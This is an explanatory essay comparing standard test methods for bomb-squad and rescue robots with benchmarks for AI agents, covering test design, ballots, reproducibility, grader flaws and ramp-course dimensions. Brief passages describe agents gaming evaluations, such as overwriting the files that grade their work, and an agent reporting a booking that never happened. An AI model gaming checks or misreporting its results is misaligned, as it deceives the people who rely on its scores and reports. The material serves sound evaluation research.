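# What standard test methods for robots teach about reproducible evaluation of AI agents

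## What is a standard test method, and what is an evaluation environment for AI agents?

A standard test method is an agreed apparatus, procedure and metric for measuring what a product can do. It does not dictate the product's design or, by itself, set a pass mark. Since 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed such methods for the robots that bomb squads and search teams send into places too dangerous for people, and the standards body ASTM International publishes them. Each method describes its test in enough detail that laboratories in Texas and Germany can build the same course and compare their results.

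People who test AI agents want comparable results too. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and seeing the results. Its test course is software. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) count more than 200 agent test suites that have appeared since 2024. The suites differ in task format, environment and scoring, and developers typically report scores on only a few, so readers often cannot tell whether two published scores measure the same thing. Robot testers have worked on a similar problem for two decades.

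### The four elements of a robot test

In NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, every standard test method consists of an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a fault condition. In a terrain test, for example, the robot drives a figure-of-eight path around pylons inside a walled area, over a surface such as sand, gravel or wooden ramps.

The apparatus is the physical object or course, here the walls, pylons and surface, including the ramp dimensions. NIST wants it to be cheap and easy to build in any country. It also wants a range of difficulty, so that weak robots can earn a score and strong ones are still challenged. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* compares a good test to a measuring stick long enough for both ends of the range.

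The procedure is a script for the operator and the test administrator. The operator sits out of sight and earshot of the course, so has to rely on the robot's cameras and controls. NIST lets developers build their own copy of the course and practise on it for as long as they like, so that nothing in the test surprises them.

The metric is a number, such as the distance the robot covers or how many repetitions it completes. A repetition is one attempt at the task, and a trial is the counted series of repetitions, usually 10 to 30. Dividing the metric by the elapsed time gives a rate, which for the terrain test is in metres per minute. The guide emphasizes completing the task repeatedly and treats time per task as a secondary measure of efficiency.

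A fault is an event that the method defines in advance as a failed repetition. For example, the robot may get stuck or break down, or the software at the operator's control station may fail. The guide, from about 2013, listed only the first three elements, and the web page added the fault condition as a fourth. This addition is useful because, without a written rule, one administrator might record a stalled robot as a failure while another might push it and continue the test.

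### Specifications and certification

The word "standard" covers several kinds of document. ASTM International's *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023) define a test method as "a definitive procedure that produces a test result", and a specification as "an explicit set of requirements" that a product must satisfy. A practice gives instructions for an operation that yields no test result, such as packing a robot for shipment. For a stair-climbing robot, a specification might require tracks and set a maximum weight, while a test method would describe the stairs to use and how to count the robot's climbs.

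NIST chose to write test methods instead of defining a "standard robot". It accepts that equipment specifications can lower costs and make parts compatible, but argues that they can also hinder innovation. According to the guide, buyers who drew up long lists of requirements also often included ones that competed with one another, and ended up disappointed, overcharged or both. NIST would rather they choose among combinations of capabilities that real robots have demonstrated.

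Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, person or laboratory meets a stated requirement. It needs a threshold, which the users of the test methods set themselves. For operators, NIST gives only an example of the thresholds a community might choose: novice below 40% of an expert's rate of success, proficient from 40% to 79%, and expert from 80%. *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program* (Saidi, 2026) describes the same arrangement for aerial drones, where each organisation sets thresholds to suit its own airspace and missions.

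In practice, measurements and requirements are less separate than these definitions suggest. NIST reports that military and civilian buyers have used the ground tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots. Once a buyer writes a test score into a contract, the score becomes part of a requirement, and an error in the test can lead the buyer to choose the wrong robot.

### Who writes the tests

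In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began a multi-year partnership with NIST to develop the tests. According to NIST's guide, many emergency services already owned robots but had trouble deploying them effectively, and found it hard to judge new ones apart from their marketing. DHS has remained the main sponsor, with support from the Department of Justice and several military bodies, according to NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*.

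The standards pass through ASTM's committee on homeland security, E54. NIST's *Standards Working Groups* lists the robot group as a task group under the committee's subcommittee on operational equipment, but the group has since become a subcommittee, E54.09. In 2022, the sponsor and the principal developer of the tests chaired the committee and the subcommittee. A DHS official chaired E54, and Adam Jacoff, a NIST engineer, chaired E54.09, as the title page of Jacoff (2022), in *Ground Tests*, shows.

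NIST counts more than 50 test methods for ground, aerial and maritime robots in the suite, though that figure seems to include drafts. ASTM International's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* lists 24 active standards, of which 21 are test methods, and 26 proposals. Only one active standard mentions aerial robots in its title and none mentions aquatic robots, so the active standards mostly cover ground robots.

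A second ASTM committee, F45, covers industrial and commercial robots: robotic arms, driverless vehicles, and the sensors on both. It dates from 2014 and has more than 140 members. ASTM International's 2025 fact sheet on the committee lists ten standards, only three of which are test methods. Much of the rest is about how to describe a test, with separate practices for recording a vehicle's configuration, the surrounding conditions and the obstacles in its way. *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025), by the committee's chair, lists two newer practices and a larger number of drafts on grasping, assembly and legged robots.

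Organisations other than ASTM also develop standards for testing robots. 李 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reported the release of the first international standard for testing legged robots, a project led by Chinese experts. NIST's April 2026 proposal, *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, takes most of its tasks from test methods that NIST had already standardised.

An ASTM standard becomes official through a consensus ballot, in which consensus means meeting set voting thresholds. A task group writes a draft, and the subcommittee votes on it. ASTM International's *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026) requires at least 60% of the official voters to return a ballot and two thirds of the votes for or against to be in favour. The main committee votes next, with a threshold of 90% in favour, while the whole membership has a chance to object.

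The subcommittee must address every negative vote on a draft. The objector may withdraw the vote, perhaps after a wording change. If the subcommittee finds the objection persuasive, the draft comes off the ballot. To overrule the objection, members must give reasons and pass the decision by a two-thirds vote. According to ASTM International, even a member without an official vote can hold up a document by objecting, until the committee has considered the objection. Committees must review each standard in full every five years.

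Each company gets one official vote, however many employees attend. ASTM International's *Committee Balance and Voting Requirements* limits producers, the firms that make or sell the product, to half the votes. Users, consumers and those with a general interest, such as academics and testing laboratories, hold the rest. NIST says its robot group represents developers, users and test administrators equally. ASTM's rule is weaker because it guarantees only that producers cannot outvote everyone else.

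### An agent fixes a bug

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, explains most of the vocabulary of agent evaluation. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to fix a program's login code, which lets a visitor in when the password field is empty.

The evaluation begins when a program copies the faulty code into a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can read files and run commands without affecting anything outside it. The language model only produces text. Software called the scaffold supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and returns the contents. The model may then request an edit and a run of the code's tests, read the error messages and request further edits, until it stops or reaches a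 limit.

A grader then decides whether the agent completed the task. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. Here, a program tries to log in with an empty password and with none at all, and checks that the login code rejects both attempts. Other graders might look for a blocked attempt in the security log or rate the quality of the new code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects, uses similar checks. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

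Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation. Likewise, the test for the login fault checks the repaired code, not the agent's closing message.

Every kind of grader has faults. Programs are fast and consistent, but they can reject a valid answer that differs from the expected form. Models handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts vary from run to run. Human experts are slow and expensive. Shi and colleagues audited the hardest tasks from more than 30 test suites and rejected about a third as broken. In one rejected task, the grader required particular log messages that the instruction had never mentioned, so a correct repair failed. A low score may therefore reflect a defect in the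 test, just as a badly built ramp could lower the score of a sound robot.

Two terms can mislead readers who move between the fields. Both Anthropic and Shi and colleagues call a single attempt a "trial", where robot testers would say "repetition". They also call the scaffold a "harness", while Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the whole test. More importantly, Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, so the score belongs to the combination.

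### Repeatability and reproducibility

If a laboratory sends a robot around its terrain course on Monday and again on Tuesday, with the same equipment, and gets nearly the same result, the result has good repeatability. If a second laboratory builds its own copy of the course, tests the same configuration and also gets nearly that result, it has good reproducibility. Repeatability does not guarantee reproducibility. A laboratory that has cut all its ramps slightly too steep will get the same low score every day, so repeating the test there will not reveal the error.

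ASTM International requires every test method to end with a statement of precision and bias, because a ballot shows only that members accept the method and can't establish either property. Precision describes how widely repeated results scatter, and bias describes any systematic distance from an accepted value.

Sources disagree about how reproducible robot tests are. NIST holds that users can directly compare results from different sites and different times. Norton cites a 2022 experiment by Dasari and colleagues in which two laboratories ran five learning methods "identically" on pouring, scooping, insertion and zipping tasks, and the results varied by about 20%. Dasari and colleagues concluded that absolute scores on such tasks are meaningless. The two positions may be compatible, since driving a robot around a plywood course by remote control is easier to replicate than pouring with a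 robot arm that has learned the task. But the experiment shows that two laboratories can try hard to match their set-ups and still fall short.

Repeatability also depends on the machine being tested. Norton describes an established procedure for measuring how precisely an industrial arm returns to a position, and notes that the procedure does not give consistent results on a humanoid robot. A method that works for one class of system may need new evidence that it works for another.

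AI agents raise both problems in a new form. The same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so comparisons need success rates over many repetitions. Copying the test is easier in one respect, because files, unlike physical apparatus, do not warp. Shi and colleagues converted more than 80 suites to a common format and checked the copies with "parity experiments". They ran the same agent with the same settings several times on the original and converted versions, then compared the averages. This checks whether two versions of a test agree, but independent laboratories could still differ in ways it would not reveal.

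### A hypothesis about counterparts

The table below pairs the robot elements with software elements that seem to correspond to them. These pairs are hypotheses. A pair holds up if the software element, like the physical one, lets a second team run the test and get a comparable result. The last column gives a reason why each pair might fail.

| Robot test | Proposed counterpart for agents | Reason for doubt |
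|---|---|---|
| Apparatus | Sandbox and task files | Outside software and websites can change after the test's release |
| Procedure | Task instruction, with limits on time and tools | Robot teams may practise; a model that met the task in training may have memorised the answer (contamination) |
| Metric | Share of repetitions that the grader passes | The share depends on which tasks the suite includes |
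| Fault condition | The grader's rule for failure | A grader can reject correct work |
| Configuration | Model version, scaffold and settings | Outsiders may be unable to inspect or freeze a model that a company hosts |
| Remote operator | No clear counterpart | A robot's score measures a person and a machine together |
| Consensus ballot | Code review by a suite's maintainers | Users and independent testers have no guaranteed vote |

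## How is a job turned into a test, and does the test predict the job?

Testers can't try a bomb-disposal robot on every bomb it may encounter, so they choose smaller tasks to represent the job. If those tasks leave out something the job requires, laboratories can reproduce each other's results and still learn little about how the robot will perform in the field. People who write tests for AI agents also have to choose tasks that represent a larger job. NIST's robot programme is a useful comparison because it documented how users' needs were turned into test apparatus.

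### From requirements to a ballot

NIST began by asking users what they needed from robots. Between November 2004 and February 2005 it held three workshops for members of the National Guard and of 20 search-and-rescue task forces under FEMA, the US disaster agency. *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Messina, Jacoff and colleagues, 2005) lists the 103 requirements that came out of the workshops. To keep the discussion concrete, the responders considered 13 categories of robot, from small "peek robots" that a rescuer throws into a building to submersibles that inspect underwater structures.

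Each requirement came with a metric. Radio range was measured in metres, set-up time in minutes and initial training in hours. Other metrics were cruder, such as a four-point scale for water resistance and a yes or no for adjustable lighting.

To decide where to start, 13 task forces marked the robot categories to which each requirement applied, and NIST kept the requirements that applied most widely. A requirement had to reach a median of at least ten categories, for example, with no task force counting fewer than eight. Twenty-one passed, and NIST added five closely related ones. Eight of the ten logistics requirements passed, including weight and set-up time, but none of the 12 mobility requirements did. The vote settled only the starting order, and terrain and stair tests later became a large part of the suite.

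Engineers then build a prototype apparatus that isolates one skill and take it to field exercises. *DHS/NIST Response Robot Evaluation Exercises* (Jacoff and Messina, 2007) describes the early exercises as informal events at responders' own training sites, where responders tried robots alongside engineers and refined the requirements. *Emergency Response Robot Evaluation Exercise* (Jacoff, Huang and colleagues, 2012) describes an iterative process in which researchers, manufacturers and responders all take part in prototyping and validation. By about 2013, NIST had hosted eight exercises with more than 120 robots, and participants had validated more than 40 test methods.

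NIST validates tests only in a limited sense. It uses the exercises to find out whether a test challenges current robots and highlights the best of them, but does not list comparison with real deployments as a purpose of the exercises. Once responders and test administrators accept the apparatus, the ASTM committee votes on it.

### What competitions add

Competitions supply many attempts by very different machines. Jacoff co-founded RoboCupRescue, an annual contest in which research teams compete on both prototype and standard tests. In Nagoya in 2017, the local hosts built the apparatus for more than 35 test methods, and the teams completed almost 500 trials in four days. NIST reached that number by training team members to administer one another's trials. This is also a good way to find weak points in a test script, since many newcomers have to follow it.

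NIST, which helps to run the contest, calls competitions "a main driver" of its process. Competitions also spread the tests. NIST reports that local responders keep the apparatus afterwards to train and to evaluate new robots. After the Nagoya event, the bomb squad of Washington's transit police went to NIST to train with two newly bought robots whose design had won an award at the 2006 contest.

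For its Robotics Challenge, DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked NIST to turn the lessons of the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima into tests. According to NIST, the result was eight tasks: driving a vehicle, crossing obstacles, clearing debris, opening doors, climbing a ladder, closing valves, connecting a hose and cutting through a wall. At the trials in December 2013, robots attempted the tasks one at a time, with a limit of 30 minutes per task and points for each of three sub-tasks. Eight of the 16 teams went on to the finals, where DARPA planned to have each robot perform all eight tasks in a row, without power cables or safety lines.

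The challenge showed that engineers can turn a real emergency into repeatable tasks in less than three years. But one accident is a small sample, and a robot that does well on valves and ladders may still be unsuited to a different future emergency, such as a collapsed tunnel.

### Throwing a robot over a wall

The Throw Distance test began with one buyer's requirement for reconnaissance robots under 10 kg that a person could throw over a wall or onto a roof. NIST built a wall 2.4 m high. A person takes up to two steps and throws the robot over it in any manner, and the administrator measures how far beyond the wall it lands. The operator's station is next to the wall, with a restricted view of the landing area.

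A robot could score well on distance and still break on landing, so after each throw it has to show that it still works. It drives along the nearest circle marked on the ground, which tests the steering and any delay in the controls. The operator then uses its camera to identify hazardous-material labels on a barrel at the centre of the circle. If the robot carries a microphone, the operator also listens for random numbers playing inside the barrel. The test continues this way for up to 30 repetitions.

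The developers threw their own robots reluctantly at first. Their engineers then looked for ways to soften the impact, so a robot could survive ten or more throws in a row. Some changed the wheels, the sprockets or the materials. One developer gave its robot a "flight" behaviour that kept its heading and orientation in the air.

NIST judges that the delivered robots were clearly more capable and reliable than the first ones, and that without the redesigns they would "almost certainly" have failed at some point in users' hands. It gives no field records for the second judgement, but the improvements should carry over to the job because a stronger wheel also survives falls outside the test. NIST's roster for June 2011 classes the test as a prototype, so it was already leading to product changes as a draft, well before any ballot.

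### Single skills before scenarios

NIST starts with abstract tasks made of lumber, pipes and buckets before moving to realistic scenarios, which Jacoff told Federal News Network are everyone's first thought. He compared the abstract tasks to the calisthenics that a sports team does before a practice match.

There are two reasons for this order. A realistic scene such as a rubble pile is hard to copy at another site, and NIST accepts that complex surroundings limit both repeatability and reproducibility. Realistic scenes also make failures hard to diagnose. If a robot fails to bring a package out of a bus, the cause may be the radio, the steps or the gripper, whereas a test of one skill leaves fewer possible causes.

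The scenarios come next. In one, an operator 150 m away uses the robot to remove suspicious packages from a commuter bus. The packages weigh 5 or 10 kg and lie under seats, on seats and on overhead shelves. In another, the robot explores a disused underground missile silo with steep stairs, uneven floors and poor radio reception.

NIST places parts of its standard apparatus, such as eye charts, hazard labels and inspection targets, in these scenes. Each scene contains several targets, which serve as repetitions. If a robot identifies 18 of 20 labels in the laboratory and 11 of 20 in the silo, with the same labels and scoring, the drop of seven is an estimate of how much the surroundings reduced its performance. This estimate does not separate the effect of darkness from that of the radio. To measure such effects separately, NIST varies lighting and other conditions one at a time on the abstract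 courses.

### Does passing the tests predict success?

According to NIST, a robot and its operator will probably fail at a mission if they cannot complete the tests chosen for it. If they complete the tests reliably, success is "much more likely", but NIST does not promise it. Messina and colleagues had similarly called their first list of requirements "necessary, but not sufficient" for a useful robot.

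A robot can pass a test for every skill a job requires and still fail often on the job. NIST typically aims to show 80% reliability on each test. If a mission needs five skills in a row, and each has an independent 80% chance of success, the whole mission succeeds only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. Real skills are not independent and good robots exceed 80%, so actual success rates may differ from this estimate.

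The claim about failing depends on whether each test is a prerequisite for the job. A robot that cannot climb stairs will not reach an upper floor on its own, but it may do well in a car park. NIST therefore has users pick the tests that match their mission, and a poor choice would undermine the prediction.

Checking whether the tests predict performance on the job would require mission results for robots that passed and robots that failed. Results for the robots that failed are hard to get, because buyers who trust the tests will not deploy them. NIST's evidence is anecdotal. Its best example is Quince, a Japanese robot that had run NIST's course repeatedly. At Fukushima, Quince was the only robot to reach the second to fifth floors of the damaged reactor building, and its designer, Satoshi Tadokoro, said that it would not exist without NIST's test methods.

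Tadokoro is also a co-founder of RoboCupRescue, and one success cannot show how often robots with good scores fail. The same article reports that operators needed several weeks of training before the first robots could go in. The developer supplies an expert operator for NIST's tests, so a high score would not have predicted that delay. The article also lists robot deployments at more than 30 disaster sites from 2001 to 2013, but without test scores. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis that still lacks a systematic test.

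### Two ways for an agent test to go wrong

Agent testers often begin with whole jobs, such as repairing a program or changing an airline booking. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied how such tests fail and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist ("benchmark" is the field's usual word for a test suite). It separates two conditions:

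- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability that the test is supposed to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports success if and only if the agent has actually completed the task.

The Throw Distance test would lack task validity if the wall were only a few centimetres high, because fragile robots would survive the throw. It would lack outcome validity if the administrator misread the labels.

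The checklist recommends that developers meet these conditions by clearing away files left over from earlier tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and running an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. It also recommends looking for odd patterns in pilot runs. If agents fail only the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, those tasks may have a shortcut.

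Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. They found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, some airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests, but the grader checks only that the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. That agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

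Zhu and colleagues first present the τ-bench case as a failure of task validity and later discuss it under the outcome checks. Both descriptions fit, since an agent can pass without knowing the ticket rules and the grader cannot distinguish a refusal from silence. The two conditions help locate defects, but some defects fall under both. The table gives other examples from the same study.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
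|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout, so some faulty code passes | About 31 percentage points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for a delay command in the database log, even if the database never ran it | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent on those tasks |
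| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | Up to 100% with no task solved |

CVE-Bench was still in development, and its makers used the checklist to repair it. The failures they found led to a better test, whereas the failures in Throw Distance led engineers to improve the robots. Field exercises and competitions are likewise used to improve a prototype test apparatus.

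More recent audits suggest that such defects are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major defects in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those that involve agents or tools. In one kind of defect, the instructions call for examining a project's history with a program that the sandbox does not contain. When the researchers removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a suite of command-line tasks. The ranking of models also changed.

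These rates are estimates, because the auditing agent makes mistakes. It found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. People checked 11 further findings by hand and fully confirmed eight. Wang and colleagues trace many defects to the experts who write the tasks, because they know the subject so well that they leave out context a newcomer would need. A robot developer who builds a copy of the course and practises on it would find such a gap early.

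*Veritas* (2026) provides firmer evidence about graders, because its audit ran solutions through them. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution after the auditors removed one piece of it. In Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, 27 of 82 graders accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output. The auditors used different checks on different benchmarks, so these figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks.

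Even a perfect check of the final result can miss errors in how an agent reached it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the right end state while breaking the required procedure. For example, a customer-service agent might issue the correct refund without verifying the customer's identity. If the job includes following a procedure, the grader has to examine the steps as well as the outcome.

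### Do sandboxes give up too much realism?

A sandbox leaves out much of what an agent meets in use, such as changing websites, failing services and impatient people, so good scores there may be poor predictors of performance in real work. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that controlled and live tests answer different questions, so neither can replace the other.

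BrowseComp tests web research by sending agents to the live web, where search results depend on the day and the search service. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. If one model beats another on the fixed collection, the difference is easier to attribute to the models, because both had the same material. The live version is closer to what a user would experience, but an agent may answer wrongly there because a page is missing. A controlled test can still be realistic. WebArena, for example, is a reproducible test that uses working websites hosted by the testers themselves.

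The reply works well for comparing models, but it is less useful to a buyer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed at work, because a fixed collection cannot show that. NIST's embedded apparatus suggests a way to connect the two kinds of test. Testers could give the same agent the same questions, with the same grader, first on the fixed collection and then on the live web, and report the drop in its score. Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe a similar design, called robustness evaluation, in which testers keep the agent the same and vary declared conditions. Comparing the fixed collection with the live web would require questions whose answers do not change, or a change in the facts would look like a failure of the agent.

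### Do agents have elemental skills?

NIST's approach assumes that a mission breaks down into skills that testers can measure separately, which is only partly true even of robots. NIST notes that adding an arm can make a robot worse at climbing stairs, and it recommends repeating the whole suite whenever a robot's configuration changes. RoboCupRescue also combines tests, such as having robots turn valves while standing on ramps and then on rougher terrain. But the separate tests have a clear physical basis. A 45-degree staircase is equally steep for every robot, and being good with a gripper won't get a robot up it.

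Agent benchmarks are mostly divided by type of job. Of the ten that Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed, five measure "software engineering", and the others cover cybersecurity, general assistance and interaction with an environment. Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept that tests without interaction can measure basic prerequisite skills, such as following instructions, planning and choosing the right tool, but argue that such tests miss how an agent's actions change what it sees next. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file early on may spend the rest of the task reasoning well about irrelevant code.

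Agents can also work around a missing skill more easily than robots can. An agent that handles one search tool badly may write a short program to do the search instead. This would weaken the inference from failing a skill test to failing the job, which is the stronger part of NIST's claim. But agents probably can't work around some limits, just as a robot may have no way around stairs. An agent that loses track of its instructions after an hour, for example, is unlikely to finish a day-long task by any method.

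RoboCupRescue's combined tests suggest an experiment to test how far the analogy between robots and AI agents holds. Testers could measure an agent on searching, editing and recovering from errors separately, then on tasks that require all three, and see whether the separate scores predict the combined one. If they do, a suite of small tests could screen agents before the scenarios that take more resources to run, as it does for robots. Otherwise, testers will have to rely mainly on whole jobs, which are harder to specify and grade.

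## How is a physical test specified so that anyone can rebuild it?

Once a committee has chosen a task, it has to describe the apparatus so that strangers can build it and get comparable results. It can't describe everything, because even a plywood ramp has a grain, a colour and a pattern of screws as well as a slope. Robot standards generally set tight requirements only for details that affect the result and leave the rest to the builder. The difficulty is knowing which details affect the result.

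### One number sets the size of the course

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Continuous Pitch/Roll Ramp* (E2826, 2020) describes a floor of small wooden ramps that tilt a robot forwards, backwards and sideways as it drives. The floor represents modest outdoor terrain or debris inside a building. The robot weaves around two barriers while its operator steers it from out of sight.

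Every dimension of the course depends on the minimum clearance width, W, which is the narrowest space the robot has to drive through. Testers choose W to match the spacing of obstacles where the robot will work. Jacoff suggests 60 cm for buses, planes, homes and the gaps between parked cars, and 30 cm for collapsed buildings that a robot enters through a small hole. The other dimensions follow from W:

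- The lane is 2W wide and at least 6W long.
- Each ramp slopes at 15° and covers a square of floor with sides of W/2.
- Each barrier is W long and less than 5% of W thick.

Suppose W is 120 cm. The lane is then 240 cm wide and at least 720 cm long. Each ramp covers 60 cm by 60 cm, so the shortest lane holds 4 ramps across and 12 along, or 48 ramps. Because the board on each ramp slopes at 15°, it must be 60/cos 15°, or about 62.1 cm, long to cover the square beneath it. Its high edge is 60 × tan 15°, or about 16.1 cm, above its low edge. Each barrier is 120 cm long and less than 6 cm thick.

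The table gives the same calculation for the four typical widths, in centimetres.

| W | Shortest lane | Base of each ramp | Rise of each ramp | Barrier thinner than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 × 180 | 15 × 15 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 120 × 360 | 30 × 30 | 8.0 | 3 |
| 120 | 240 × 720 | 60 × 60 | 16.1 | 6 |
| 240 | 480 × 1,440 | 120 × 120 | 32.2 | 12 |

ASTM allows other widths, but these four make efficient use of ordinary building materials. It also allows a longer lane for a large robot that needs more room to get around the barriers without leaving the ramps.

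### Why two sound results may not be comparable

ASTM warns that results from courses with different W are not comparable, because the clearances and distances differ. A robot 50 cm wide has 5 cm to spare on each side when W is 60 cm, and 35 cm when W is 120 cm. It also drives further on each lap of the larger course. Converting laps into metres per minute would correct for that, but not for the wider gap. The larger course's ramps are also twice as high, which changes the challenge for a robot with small wheels.

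The robot's path also affects what the test measures. On the figure-of-eight path, the robot always drives forwards, so it can cover a long distance in a small space. On the zig-zag path, it drives forwards to the far end and then reverses back, as it might have to in a corridor too narrow to turn in. ASTM regards the two paths as measures of different capabilities and rules out comparing their results. Jacoff dates the figure-of-eight path to 2012 and the zig-zag path to 2019, so anyone comparing old and new ramp scores needs to know which path the robot took.

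E2826 requires only a border that stops the ramps from shifting, and describes walls as an optional way to make the test harder. In a related test, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Variable Diagonal Rail* (2021), a robot crosses a timber rail laid at 45° to its path. ASTM distinguishes an open course from two sizes of walled course, and warns that results from the three are not comparable. The same caution makes sense for ramps with and without walls.

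These restrictions limit which robots can be compared. Four widths and two paths make eight separate tests, and testers can't rank a robot tested at 60 cm against one tested at 120 cm. A single size would put every robot on one scale, but if the course were wide enough for a large bomb-disposal robot, a buyer would learn little about how a small one copes with the aisle of a bus.

### Cheap board and local timber

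Builders can make the ramp surface from plywood, oriented strand board (OSB, a panel of pressed wood strands) or a similar material. ASTM calls for "a relatively consistent low-friction surface", but its description of the ramp gives no friction value. It controls friction by naming familiar materials, so builders don't have to measure it.

Specifying a board's material leaves some room for error, because its two faces can differ in texture. RoboCup's *Arena Assembly Guide 2019*, written for the rescue-robot competition, tells builders to put the rougher side up. A laboratory that put the smoother side up would still be using a permitted material, but its robots might slip more.

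The barriers need even less control. They can be solid or porous and made of any material, as long as the operator can see where to steer. ASTM also wants them to be sturdy and easy to repair, because robots run into them.

E2826 gives every size in both metric and US units, but the conversions are not exact. For example, it pairs a width of 120 cm with 4 feet, which is 121.9 cm. ASTM treats either set of sizes as standard so that builders can use the panels and timber sold in their own country. An American builder who had to use exactly 120 cm would need to trim almost 2 cm off a standard panel. ASTM judges the differences too small to matter when comparing results.

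Two competition guides illustrate the size of such differences. The 2019 guide uses metric units and gives the top of a ramp as 55.0 by 56.5 cm. RoboCup's *Arena Assembly Guide 2022* (2022) gives the same ramp in inches, and its top converts to about 55.9 by 57.5 cm. Calculated from the side panel dimensions, the slopes are about 14.8° and 15.1°, respectively. A difference of a quarter of a degree seems unlikely to decide whether a robot gets across, but running the same robot on both versions would test this.

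Both ramps are smaller than the 60 cm squares that E2826 specifies at this scale. Eight of the smaller tops fit on one standard panel, compared with six full-size ones. ASTM itself allows builders to shrink the 120 cm course slightly to fit inside a shipping container, whose interior is less than 240 cm wide. Builders then line the container's corrugated steel walls with wood and fill any gaps beside the ramps.

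*Fabrication Guide for 2026 in Incheon, Korea* (Jacoff, 2026) states that dimensions "may vary slightly" with the materials builders can buy, to keep down the cost and the number of cuts, but it makes exceptions for some details. Builders of the tilting floors should make one and check that its angle is 15° before making more. Rail obstacles should be 10 cm high, so builders should add a spacer if the local timber is too thin. The timber in the 2019 guide, for instance, was only 9 cm thick, so the rail would have been 10% too low.

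A few of the strict dimensions are set for reasons other than scoring. For example, the new railings around each lane must be no more than 120 cm wide to fit in the shipping crate. Jacoff estimates that the timber and screws for about 100 railings cost $1,700 and that each railing takes ten minutes to assemble.

Other dimensions depend on the robot. One obstacle is an alley that testers set 10 cm wider than the robot, so large and small robots need similarly fine steering. In an earlier design, a similar gap was 120% of the robot's width. The two rules agree for a robot 50 cm wide, but a robot 1 m wide gets 10 cm of slack under the first and 20 cm under the second. A builder therefore needs the rule as well as a drawing of the alley.

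Gravel is a material that does affect the result. The 2019 guide calls for pea gravel of about 1 cm, while the 2026 guide calls for stones larger than 2.5 cm, into which robots' feet are expected to sink up to 10 cm. Both surfaces are gravel, but crossing the first does not show that a robot can cross the second.

Some designs are also too hard to build. Jacoff reports that one raised version of the ramps was "too difficult to fabricate" and did not provide the intended challenge. Jacoff also wants an easier alternative to stepfields, which are beds of posts cut to different heights, because they are the most expensive test that NIST builds. The 2019 guide has no drawing for another obstacle. It says that its author has no good design and refers builders to a colleague. Only people who can reach that colleague can build the obstacle until someone writes down what the colleague knows.

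### Light levels and readiness checks

A robot's cameras work differently in the dark, so ASTM defines two lighting conditions. A lighted environment is brighter than 150 lux, and a dark one is below 0.1 lux. ASTM puts indoor public spaces at roughly 100 to 500 lux and a clear moonlit night at about 0.01 lux. The two conditions are so far apart that laboratories are unlikely to confuse them, though a corridor at 120 lux fits neither definition.

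The categories are broad enough that a room at 160 lux and a car park in full sun both count as lighted, but glare could blind a camera only in the car park. ASTM therefore requires laboratories to record and monitor the light level, temperature and other conditions. It asks them to control these conditions only where necessary, which makes outdoor testing possible. The records may help explain why two outdoor results disagree.

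The procedure also includes a readiness check, in which the administrator confirms that W suits the place where the robot will work, that the difficulty is appropriate, and that the terrain, barriers, walls and surfaces are in good condition. Robots can knock ramps out of line or break barriers, so without the check the next robot might face a different course from the one in the drawings. A robot that does enough damage to require a repair may be charged with a fault.

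### Seven lanes at four sites

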